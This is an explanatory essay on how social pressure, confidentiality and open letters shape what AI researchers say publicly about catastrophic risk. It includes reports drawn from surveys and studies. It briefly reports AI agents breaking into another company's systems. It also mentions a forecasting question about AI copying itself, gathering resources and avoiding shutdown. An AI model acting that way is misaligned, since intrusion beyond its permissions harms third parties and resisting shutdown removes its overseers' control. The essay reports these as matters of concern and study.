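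Other pressures may have done more than the threat to equity to keep people quiet. Another former employee in that discussion, who later worked at the AI evaluation group METR, had signed the agreement but couldn't remember the financial penalties ever influencing them. This commenter thought that many lab employees and other researchers felt unable to share honest criticism beyond a few trusted people, and blamed three stronger pressures. These were ordinary confidentiality, which covers anything a person has seen at work; the labs' informal power, which ranges from being less keen to collaborate on research to making life harder for a critic's colleagues; and the wish to be seen as a neutral expert. This is one person's judgement, but it suggests that removing non-disparagement clauses would leave much of the pressure in place. The point about collaboration also applies to outside researchers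 who need a lab's help or access to its models.

On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", according to Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections*. Saunders, who signed it, included the text in the Senate testimony. The signatories listed risks from misinformation to a loss of control that could end in human extinction, and asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

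- They would not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding earned financial benefits.
- They would create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
- They would support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protected trade secrets.
- They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other methods had failed.

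The signatories argued that existing whistleblower protection was inadequate because it focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. They added that AI companies hold a lot of non-public information about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work. Confidentiality can therefore affect what outside researchers believe, even if it doesn't change any beliefs within the lab. Academics who can't see the evidence will worry too little if it is alarming and too much if it is reassuring.

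Employees have gained some protection since then. The Information reports that OpenAI updated its whistleblower policy after Anthropic took similar steps, and that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 protect whistleblowers at AI firms. AI companies had lobbied against laws with such protections, arguing that the laws could expose trade secrets. If speaking out has become less risky, some of the increase in public warnings from lab employees since 2024 may come from people who were already worried and now feel able to say so.

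### Is the alarm marketing?

Some critics suspect that AI companies talk about catastrophe to sell their products. Saying that a technology could end civilisation implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, which might attract customers and investors. The timing of the warnings encourages this suspicion. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* recounts that in June 2026 Anthropic published a paper arguing that AI was approaching recursive self-improvement, and Amodei called for binding regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observes that when labs warn of disaster while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development, critics hear "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing".

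The available accounts suggest that researchers at the labs sound more worried in private than in public. This is evidence against the accusation if it means that they don't believe the warnings. Coxon wrote after resigning from Anthropic that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press and express fear privately, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). In November 2026 at least 24 people at OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that researchers could not control the most advanced models, according to Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to* (2026). Some also said that executives were out of touch with the danger, which employees would be unlikely to tell a journalist if they were trying to promote a product.

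In the Palisade testimonials, the researchers replied directly to the accusation, saying that their fears were sincere and not marketing. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, described the labs as racing each other more or less blindfolded. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both DeepMind and OpenAI and is now chief scientist at the nonprofit Resolution, told Reuters that companies doing something very dangerous should "just slow down". He also accused them of exaggerating how much of the problem is coordination between rivals.

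Researchers' denials that their warnings are marketing prove little, because a dishonest marketer would deny it too. What these people say about their employers is better evidence. Describing the company as blindfolded is unlikely to be a marketing strategy. Saunders told the Senate that for long periods OpenAI's security was so weak that hundreds of its engineers could have stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. That claim embarrasses OpenAI and doesn't make its models look more powerful.

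The opinions of researchers with nothing to sell are even stronger evidence. Academics' median estimate matched industry's in 2023, and researchers' median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was already 5% in 2016, six years before ChatGPT. Marketing by AI companies may have spread the idea of catastrophe since then, but it can't be why researchers first took the idea seriously.

Companies have also accepted some costs. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level in the company's own safety framework. Delaying a product loses revenue, which suggests that the company's concern is more than talk. But by early September OpenAI was saying that it would soon release Astra broadly, with the most powerful cybersecurity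 features initially limited to trusted testers. A delay of only a few weeks could even earn back the lost revenue by generating headlines about the model's power.

This evidence doesn't rule out a subtler version of the accusation, that researchers may be sincerely afraid while their employers choose which of their fears to publicise. Warnings about how powerful the next model will be help a company's reputation among investors, while complaints about its security don't. What researchers say about their own sincerity can't settle whether companies make use of it.

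The testimonials also don't show how common such fears are. Palisade collected them from people who wanted to warn the public, and two dozen anonymous sources are a small fraction of the staff at two large companies. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported in February that most people at the labs were still confident they could steer the technology without serious harm to society. Opinion may have shifted since July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. A source told Axios that the incident had led to "a lot of real concern" among researchers at the labs (Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026)).

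### Self-interest, selection and first-hand sight

Interviewees in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) gave three explanations for the split between labs and universities: selection, proximity to progress and hype. Commercial self-interest, the motive behind hype, explains well why lab staff would believe in rapid progress. It explains much less well why some of them think their own work could kill everyone, since that belief makes a well-paid job harder to enjoy and defend.

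This is less of a problem for the selection explanation. Interviewees at the labs said that "deep believers" often leave academia to join them, and someone who already thinks AI will transform the world may also think it could destroy it. Hiring alone could then produce the gap. But labs also offer enormous salaries and research budgets, which attract people with no strong views about AI's future, so selection by belief probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

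Lab researchers prefer to explain their views by their first-hand experience. One said that people inside the labs remember what models could do two years earlier, and two years before that, and all the arguments that progress would stop, which "just turned out to be false". Outsiders can follow the same trend, but they see each model later and know less about how easily the lab built it.

Events since the interviews support the lab researchers' confidence in AI progress. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, according to The Next Web, and Field notes that AI systems have passed several of the milestones that interviewees proposed. The researchers' confidence therefore wasn't just a product of their salaries. The people closest to the technology were also surer of its progress than those further away, which is the reverse of what MacKenzie's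 certainty trough would predict. But someone can be right about how fast models improve and still be wrong about catastrophe, because experience with today's models can't show for certain how a much more capable one would behave.

Comparing former and current lab staff is a rough way to test whether working at a lab changes researchers' views. Both groups went through the same hiring process and saw some of the same progress, but former staff no longer draw a salary from the lab or see its newest models. If selection alone explained the labs' views, the two groups should agree. In the interviews, most current lab researchers saw a clear path to automated AI research, whereas the four former researchers were divided. Salary or continued access to new models may therefore matter. However, four people are far too few to rely on, and doubters may have been more likely to leave.

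Separating the effect of pay from that of access would require giving people one without the other. A lab could randomly pick academics from a group of volunteers, let them work unpaid with an unreleased model for several weeks, and compare their views of the risk with those of the volunteers it didn't pick. If the first group's views moved towards those of lab staff, first-hand experience would be a good explanation for at least part of the gap between academics and staff. The lab would also have to let the participants talk freely about what they had seen.

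## How do colleagues and public statements affect what researchers say?

Researchers who fear an AI catastrophe decide whether to say so partly based on how they expect colleagues to react. A doctoral student who expects ridicule will probably keep quiet, even if half the department privately agrees. If a respected professor speaks first, the same student may speak up too without having become more worried. The number of researchers who speak out can therefore change much faster than the number who are concerned.

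### What researchers think their colleagues believe

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group misjudge what the others believe. Suppose six of the ten people in a research group think AI could cause a catastrophe, but each assumes that hardly anyone else does. None of the six brings it up, and everyone takes the silence as a sign that the others aren't worried. The mistake can last for years because nobody voices the concern that would correct it.

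To detect pluralistic ignorance, a surveyor has to ask people both what they believe and what they think others believe. Julian Michael's team did this in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, a survey of natural language processing (NLP) researchers run in May and June 2022. The survey predates ChatGPT, so its results describe the field as it was then. Respondents agreed or disagreed with 32 statements, then guessed what share of the field's active researchers would agree with each, choosing from five ranges (0–20%, 20–40% and so on). The table shows six of the statements in shortened form.

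| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century | 36% | 37% |
| Understanding AGI and its risks should be a significant priority for the field | 58% | 56% |
| AI could plausibly change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% |
| Future NLP research will be good for the world | 87% | 71% |
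| Scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field | 17% | 47% |
| The field should draw more on other disciplines | 82% | 53% |

Language researchers, on average, guessed almost exactly what share of their colleagues took the possibility of catastrophe seriously, which was a large minority. But they greatly overestimated support for scaling, guessing that nearly half the field believed in it. The team suspects that popular discussion of large models didn't reflect what most researchers thought.

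An accurate average can hide many inaccurate guesses. On government regulation, the average guess was 35%, close to the actual 41%, but 31% of respondents guessed that fewer than a fifth of their colleagues would agree. Across the whole survey, individual guesses typically missed by about 20 percentage points, and completely confident respondents did slightly worse than slightly confident ones. Many language researchers may therefore have misjudged their colleagues' views on catastrophe, with overestimates and underestimates cancelling out in the average. The team adds that unsure people tend to guess near 50%, which makes guesses look more accurate on questions that divide the field than on questions where most people agree.

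Among women, 46% thought a catastrophe plausible, which implies that about a third of men did. Among people who identified as part of an under-represented minority in the field, 53% did, compared with roughly 30% of everyone else. The team suggests that people whom technology has already harmed disproportionately may trust society less to manage dangerous technology. AI Impacts found that women expected less extreme outcomes than men, but the two results are compatible, since a person can think an outcome plausible and still very unlikely.

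The question also drew many complaints. Some respondents said they would have agreed if the comparison had been milder than all-out nuclear war. Others objected to the idea that AI makes decisions at all, because people choose the training data, the design and the use of every system. The team concludes that 36% underestimates how many researchers were seriously concerned about AI's negative effects. That is probably true of negative effects in general, but people who rejected the statement as too extreme were not endorsing a risk of catastrophe.

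According to the published version of *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, 73% of respondents were academics, 58% lived in the United States and only 3% lived in China. About three-quarters followed or posted about NLP topics on Twitter. Respondents were guessing the views of the whole field, including people who didn't take the survey, so some guesses that looked wrong may have been accurate. The survey also can't show whether scientists at frontier labs today know what their immediate colleagues believe.

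### How one person's silence can keep nine others quiet

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter proposed a model of how people decide to join a riot, strike or other collective act. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. Someone with a threshold of zero will act alone, and someone with a threshold of five waits until five others have acted.

Suppose ten researchers are all worried about catastrophic AI risk, but each will say so publicly only after a certain number of the others have. The first needs no one else to have spoken, the second needs one person, the third needs two, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. The first researcher speaks, which prompts the second, then the third, until all ten have spoken.

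If the second researcher's threshold rises from 1 to 2 and the others stay the same, the first researcher still speaks. The second and third each need two people to have spoken, and only one has. The rest need at least three, so everyone but the first researcher stays silent. The average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6, but the number of speakers falls from ten to one.

All 20 researchers are equally worried, but a journalist who visited both groups would probably report that the first was in uproar over AI risk and that the second contained one eccentric. If a single researcher at another company spoke out and the second group took notice, the count would rise to two, the two people with thresholds of 2 would join in, and eventually all ten would.

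Real researchers care about who has spoken as well as how many people have. One warning from a chief scientist may count for more than 20 from interns. A person's threshold may also depend on what they would risk by speaking, so it will usually be lower for signing a cautious letter than for resigning. The model's more serious weakness is that nobody can observe thresholds in advance. Almost any outcome fits some set of thresholds, so the model is more useful for explaining why waves of public concern are hard to predict than for showing what caused a particular wave.

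### Four statements and the people who signed them

An open letter makes it easier to speak out because the organisers can collect names privately and publish them together, so nobody has to be the only speaker. Since 2023, researchers have signed four prominent statements about advanced AI.

| Statement | Request | Some of the signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk |
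| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe, and strong public support | Hinton, Bengio, Russell, and public figures including Prince Harry and Steve Bannon |
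| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | US support for an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research | 1,171 employees of frontier labs, including Dario Amodei |

The heads of the leading labs signed the extinction statement, which committed them to nothing in particular, but not the pause letter or the superintelligence statement, which would have stopped work their companies were doing. Amodei and other senior lab figures signed again in 2026, this time to request tools that might make a slowdown possible. The threshold model would predict this pattern if signing has greater downsides when a letter demands more. But the pattern would also appear if lab leaders thought AI was dangerous but a pause was a bad idea, so we can't tell from the signatures alone which explanation is right.

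People also sign the same text for different reasons. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then students at MIT, contacted the first hundred signatories of the pause letter to ask about their motives. Although newspapers had widely treated the letter as a warning of doom, relatively few of those they reached were worried mainly about a threat to humanity's existence, and many didn't expect the pause to happen. A count of signatures would therefore overstate how many researchers feared extinction, though it might fairly measure how many thought development was moving too fast.

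The July 2026 statement is the most useful of the four for studying frontier labs, because only people who worked at AI companies could sign it. Of the first 20 names listed on the *Pacing the Frontier* website, eight are from Anthropic, four from Google, four from OpenAI or its foundation, three from Meta and one from Thinking Machines, a smaller lab. Only two of the 20 have "alignment" in their job titles. Most are founders, chief scientists or other senior managers, so they are a poor guide to the jobs and employers of the other 1,151 signatories. The total alone is also not enough to calculate what share of lab employees signed, because that depends on how many people at each company had the chance.

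The signatories' comments on the website range from fear of catastrophe to more ordinary worries about governance. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a deadly race that no company will leave on its own. Laura Weidinger of Google compared AI to electricity and wanted society to introduce it more deliberately. Christian Ryan of Anthropic stressed what an American-backed effort would do for the liberty and prosperity of other countries. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signatories and said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). He said they wanted the option of slowing down later, with support from a third party.

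John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that the labs may need ways to coordinate, a reason that concerns colleagues more than governments. Common knowledge, the opposite of pluralistic ignorance, means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A scientist at Meta may have suspected for months that people at Anthropic wanted a way to slow down. After July, the scientist could see their names on the statement and be confident that they had seen the names of people at Meta.

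Senior managers' signatures probably mattered as well. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, both signed the statement, so a junior researcher there had little reason to fear punishment for signing too. But the managers' signatures also make a junior colleague's support less informative, because agreeing with the boss is easy. Some employees may have signed out of loyalty, or because everyone else on their team had. The statement also came shortly after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, so the signatories may have been reacting to that event as well as to one another.

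### The week after Jacob Coxon resigned

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Coxon had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns general abilities from huge amounts of data. Coxon was an unusual critic because pretraining researchers make models more capable, and many of the best-known earlier departures had come from safety teams. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon left two months before any Anthropic equity would have vested. That removed one reason to suspect the warning was meant to raise the company's value.

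Several current employees soon agreed in public. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected their posts with the time of each.

| Time after Coxon's post | Who | Position | What they posted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour 23 minutes | Evan Hubinger | Alignment science lead, Anthropic | Coxon is correct, and the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade is above 10% |
| 4 hours 38 minutes | Jason Wolfe | Technical staff, OpenAI | Unsure about literal extinction, but AI could go badly in several ways and the pace is terrifying |
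| 16 hours | Anna Wang | Technical staff, Anthropic, formerly at Google DeepMind | Coxon's view is common among colleagues |
| 21 hours | Drake Thomas | Technical staff, Anthropic | Would give up all equity for a 1% better chance of survival |

Wolfe was replying to Hubinger rather than to Coxon, which is what we would expect if each person speaks out only after enough others have. Hubinger had shown that a team leader could agree with a departing critic and stay in the job, and that may have mattered more to an employee of another lab than the resignation did. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Coxon also suggested other AI researchers consider taking "this moment to call for different conditions". A commentator in Fortune (2026) thought the post had given uncomfortable researchers an opening to speak out.

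Others outside the labs or in senior positions within them also spoke up. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Chivers reported that Paul Christiano, one of the founders of technical alignment research, now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. According to Axios, Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, said that concern generally rises with seniority at AI developers. Marks was only giving an impression, and in AI Impacts' survey concern declined slightly with experience.

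Other insiders had given similar warnings before Coxon. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 over its safety culture, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with the message that "the world is in peril". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Leike's post had 6.1 million views and Sharma's about 1 million within two days, while Coxon's passed 100 million within days.

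Lichtenberg argues that the public was more willing to listen in September because opinion had turned against data centres earlier in the year. Lichtenberg also points to an availability cascade, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, regardless of the evidence. True and false warnings can spread this way equally easily, so the 100 million views are not evidence that Coxon was right or had a better argument than Leike or Sharma.

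Those explanations concern the general public, but most researchers at the labs had probably heard the extinction argument many times, and they could judge the models for themselves. They lacked recent evidence that they could speak out, and by September they had several examples. More than a thousand of them had signed the July statement. Earlier in September, Pachocki had said that the speed and direction of AI development called for "extreme caution", according to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*. In the threshold model, each of these acts would have raised the number of people whom later speakers had seen speak out, so Coxon may have needed to add only a little.

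Zeteo's journalists asked what had taken the insiders so long. Some may have been afraid to speak out alone. Others may have become more worried over the summer as the models improved, or may have wanted attention. Hubinger's reply alone had 40 million views when Zeteo published its list. We can't tell from the timing of the posts which of these explanations is right. But Coxon's post probably didn't persuade Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and had presumably considered the risk of extinction before that evening.

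Zeteo named only nine experts who spoke publicly, including Coxon, while the labs employ thousands of people. Most employees posted nothing that attracted attention, and they may have disagreed, been cautious or disliked social media.

People who agreed about the danger still disagreed about what to do. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported that six AI companies signed an accord with the White House in October and that AI safety advocates were clashing over strategy by November.

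### A proposal to stop work together

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, an online forum post from May 2026, proposed a way for lab researchers to do more than sign a letter. It starts from the idea that some researchers keep building systems they fear because they feel powerless to change anything alone. Each would promise to stop work on advancing AI for at least K months, but only if at least N employees of every frontier lab made the same promise. The post doesn't specify K or N. To keep the promise, researchers could take a holiday or unpaid leave, walk out, or come to work and refuse to do anything except safety projects.

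Organisers would first survey lab employees on whether any version of the pledge was acceptable. If so, they would build a secure website that checked each person's employer and kept the names secret until enough people had signed. The site would publish a running count for each lab without naming the lab. The post cites as its inspiration the biologists who agreed not to create mirror life, a hypothetical form of life built from mirror-image molecules.

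A conditional pledge addresses the problem in Granovetter's model. In the second group of ten researchers, only one person spoke because the other nine were each waiting for others to speak. If a pledge took effect only once all ten had signed, nobody would be exposed alone. Everyone would be willing to sign, because even the most cautious researcher needs only nine others.

The requirement to reach N at every lab makes the real proposal much harder to trigger. The post suggests including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. If N were 100, and 300 people signed at each of six labs but only 99 at the seventh, 1,899 researchers would have promised to stop but none would have to. Dropping the most reluctant labs would make the threshold easier to reach, but researchers elsewhere may refuse to stop while a rival carries on. A commenter estimated that the labs they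 considered untrustworthy were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would need the staff of xAI to take part.

Walking out would also be far riskier for each person than signing a letter. Researchers who walked out could lose their jobs, and those in the United States on H-1B work visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Employees in China might face consequences from the government as well as from their employer. By the post's own account, it has no way to confirm that someone works at a lab without some risk that the lab finds out.

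According to the post, the plan would be useful even if it failed. A high count would show that many researchers were willing to make a sacrifice, and a low one would undermine the argument that the industry can regulate itself. But a low count could also create the pluralistic ignorance that the pledge was supposed to overcome. A worried researcher who saw that only four colleagues had signed might conclude that almost nobody shared the worry, even if most of the others did and were afraid that the website would leak their names.

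### Close communities

Researchers hear most about AI risk from the people they work with, and those people often think alike. Roytburg and Miller's study of conference papers found that safety and ethics researchers mostly write with others in their own community. Of all possible pairs of a safety author and an ethics author, 16.9% were connected by a chain of five or fewer co-authorships. If the labels "safety" and "ethics" had been assigned at random in the same network, the figure would have been 21.5%.

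Roytburg and Miller describe the links between the safety and ethics communities as fragile because they depend on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest routes between the two communities, but the same 1% still lay on 52.9% when the safety and ethics labels were randomly shuffled. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few people co-authoring with very many others, rather than from the divide between safety and ethics. Removing the 100 best-connected authors raised the share of collaborations within a community only from 83.1% to 85.8%.

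The safety and ethics communities are more separate than they would be by chance, but they are not cut off from each other. Their members may also read each other's work and argue with each other without writing papers together. It is also unclear from the data whether people adopt their co-authors' concerns or choose co-authors who already share theirs.

In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, a 2024 ethnography, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the part of the AI safety community with roots in effective altruism and longtermism, the view that people should give great weight to the distant future. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), they observed its forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They found a shared jargon, close-knit networks that rely heavily on trust and reputation, and a small group with a large influence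 on policy. They also saw a risk of monoculture, in which people who learn from the same sources make the same mistakes.

Those features could affect what members say about catastrophe. Jargon lets insiders discuss a scenario quickly, but it can make a speculative idea sound like an established result. When people rely on reputation, a respected figure's estimate may become the starting point for everyone else's. A newcomer who doubts that AI will kill anyone may hesitate to say so at an event where most of the people who offer jobs and grants believe it might.

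None of this is unique to AI safety. Physicists have jargon and famous names too, and the doctoral student who feared the "crackpot" label was describing social pressure in the opposite direction at a university. But physicists can usually settle an argument with an experiment, while a community that predicts an event that has never happened has few observations to correct it. Its members can test claims about current models, but the results only partly constrain forecasts about much more powerful ones.

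### Do colleagues create concern or reveal it?

Critics who see an echo chamber think researchers are alarmed largely because the people around them are. Alternatively, researchers may form their views for other reasons, and colleagues may affect only when they feel able to express them. Both can happen at once, but an echo chamber would make widespread public warnings much weaker evidence of danger. Agreement among 50 scientists is informative if they reached their conclusion separately, but if 49 of them copied the other one, those 49 add no evidence.

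Economists call the second case an information cascade. It is easy to confuse with Granovetter's threshold model because both would produce the same public record, with researchers speaking up after their colleagues do. In an information cascade, a researcher treats colleagues' warnings as evidence and becomes more worried, whereas in a threshold model the researcher was already worried and treats the warnings as a sign that it is safe to speak.

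There is some evidence that researchers copy one another's risk estimates. On the day after Coxon resigned, Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction was a reasonable estimate, Zeteo reported. Hubinger has given a similar figure, as has Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. They belong to a community that has discussed such estimates for years, so they may not have reached the number independently. Ten per cent is also a convenient round number for anyone who thinks that a disaster is unlikely but far too likely to accept. The shared figure is better evidence that these researchers are seriously worried than that the true risk is near 10%.

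Surveys suggest that public statements have not created much concern across the wider field. The pause letter and the extinction statement both appeared between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, yet the share of researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. The two surveys had different respondents, and concern might have fallen further without the statements, but the drop is hard to reconcile with a large persuasive effect.

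Concern was also common before any of the four statements existed. In 2023 it extended even to respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines. These respondents probably spent little time in the forums that Ahmed's team studied, so an echo chamber can't easily explain their concern.

Social influence could still explain whatever part of the gap in concern between safety specialists and the wider field is not due to worried people choosing safety work. Newcomers to safety work spend their days with people who share their worry, but nobody has followed them long enough to see whether their risk estimates rise. The case for social influence is therefore strongest inside the safety community and the labs, where researchers know one another well, and weakest for the thousands of ML researchers who answer anonymous surveys.

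Social pressure at the labs may now also discourage sceptics from speaking. In February, according to Axios, most employees were confident that they could steer AI safely. Those who were still confident in September would have found it awkward to say that the fears were exaggerated, because they would have been contradicting colleagues who had just told millions of people that everyone might die. Critics of the industry might also have accused them of protecting their shares. If they kept quiet, a new employee who judged opinion by what people posted would overestimate how worried the staff were, just as language researchers in 2022 overestimated how many of their colleagues believed in scaling.

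## Which arguments and events change researchers' minds?

Colleagues affect whether researchers voice their beliefs about catastrophic risk, but the beliefs can change too. Since 2022, several teams have tested whether arguments change them. People new to the subject often changed their minds, but those with firm views rarely did, even after weeks of discussion.

### Conversations and readings

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of the field. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates picked 92 of them at random from submissions to NeurIPS or ICML, so most had not sought a conversation about AI risk. Gates asked when AGI might arrive, then presented the alignment problem and instrumental convergence as reasons to think highly intelligent systems would be dangerous.

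Of the 95 researchers who responded to the argument about alignment, 55 accepted it at some point in the conversation. Researchers in computer vision and language processing accepted it less often than those in robotics, though the groups were small. Most of those who rejected it expected developers to solve the problem in the normal course of their work, catch faults in testing, or avoid writing a flawed objective. Some pointed out that people have badly aligned goals too.

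Researchers who thought AGI was possible were more receptive to both arguments, and some changed their minds about whether it was possible as they talked. Thirty said at some point that AGI would never happen, but nine of them also estimated when it would. Gates's team checked four of those nine transcripts and found that the estimate came after the claim that AGI would never happen.

Five or six months after their interviews, 51% of the people Gates contacted again said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. That is a lot for a single conversation, but they were reporting to their interviewer, there was no comparison group, and a lasting effect need not mean more worry. Gates had also asked 58 people whether they had changed their minds, and 24 said yes. That share probably overstates the immediate effect, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated.

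For *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Collin Burns then asked about 28 conference authors to rate eight written or recorded introductions to AI safety for how much they liked them, agreed with them and learned from them. Their favourite was a series of posts by the ML researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who argues that larger AI systems can behave in qualitatively new ways. Gates's talk about the interviews came second. They gave the lowest ratings to an essay by Ajeya Cotra on how current training methods could produce misaligned models and a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on AI systems that seek power, both of which effective altruists tend to like. The ML researchers complained of philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear, and asked for empirical evidence.

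Readers of the results objected that Gates and Burns had not asked how much each piece changed anyone's mind. Steinhardt's posts contain no explicit claim about existential risk, so a researcher could agree with them completely and carry on as before. Gates's talk is a better sign that researchers will listen to the case for catastrophe, because it is entirely about alignment. One reader suggested swapping the authors' names to see whether a "speculative" argument would seem deeper with a famous ML researcher's name on it, but nobody appears to have tried this.

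### A tournament with prizes for persuasion

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people, some of them experts on existential threats and others superforecasters. They estimated risks from AI, nuclear weapons and disease, explained their reasoning, and could earn money by persuading others. Few changed their minds, even among the most active participants, according to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 2%.

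Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that four months of discussion should have brought the two sides closer if people had weighed the evidence impartially. They suspect that participants looked for evidence confirming what they already thought, and did so more freely on questions that would not be resolved for decades. The most worried participants made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

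The participants gave more mundane explanations. One waited over a week for replies and had forgotten the question by the time they came. Another doubted that anyone could resolve such complicated disagreements in a comment thread. Most teammates appeared only as anonymous usernames. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Some critics thought the superforecasters had never absorbed the arguments for AI risk, while others thought the experts had spent too long among people who agreed with them.

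### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the institute tested those complaints with fewer people and much more contact. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics who had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. The 11 concerned participants were safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well. The team began its search for them with suggestions from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

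The sceptics read background material on AI risk and could question specialists. The two groups argued on a forum, and every two weeks each person had a video call with someone from the other side. On these calls, they had to summarise each other's views. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The definition excluded a future in which machines ruled over a large and prosperous human population.

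| Group | Median time spent | Median estimate at start | Median estimate at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 80 hours | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 31 hours | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics hardly moved as a group, as their median rose slightly and their mean fell. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six gave a reason unrelated to the sceptics, saying they were encouraged by how seriously politicians and the public were taking the danger just after GPT-4's release. Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

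The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates for 2100. They and the organisers proposed about 250. One of the best was whether METR, the AI evaluation group, or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The team calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

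A hypothetical example shows why even a good crux does little to bring researchers into agreement. A sceptic puts the risk at 1% and thinks METR has a 10% chance of making such a discovery. The discovery would raise the sceptic's estimate to 5.5%, and its absence would lower it to 0.5%. A concerned researcher puts the risk at 25% and the chance of the discovery at 50%, and would go up to 30% with it or down to 20% without it. The gap between them, now 24 points, would widen to 24.5 if METR made the discovery and shrink to 19.5 if it didn't. An alarming result would therefore change both people's minds without bringing them closer together, and most of the agreement would come from years in which nothing alarming happened.

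The two groups also tended to want different evidence. The concerned participants' best questions were about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. For a related paper, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to generate 75 forecasting questions. The organisers of the 2023 debate also considered cruxes that the AI experts proposed.

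Much of the disagreement was about speed. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 (the sceptics put the chance at 90%, the concerned group at 88%). But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. The sceptics put the chance of a severe outcome in the next thousand years, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%.

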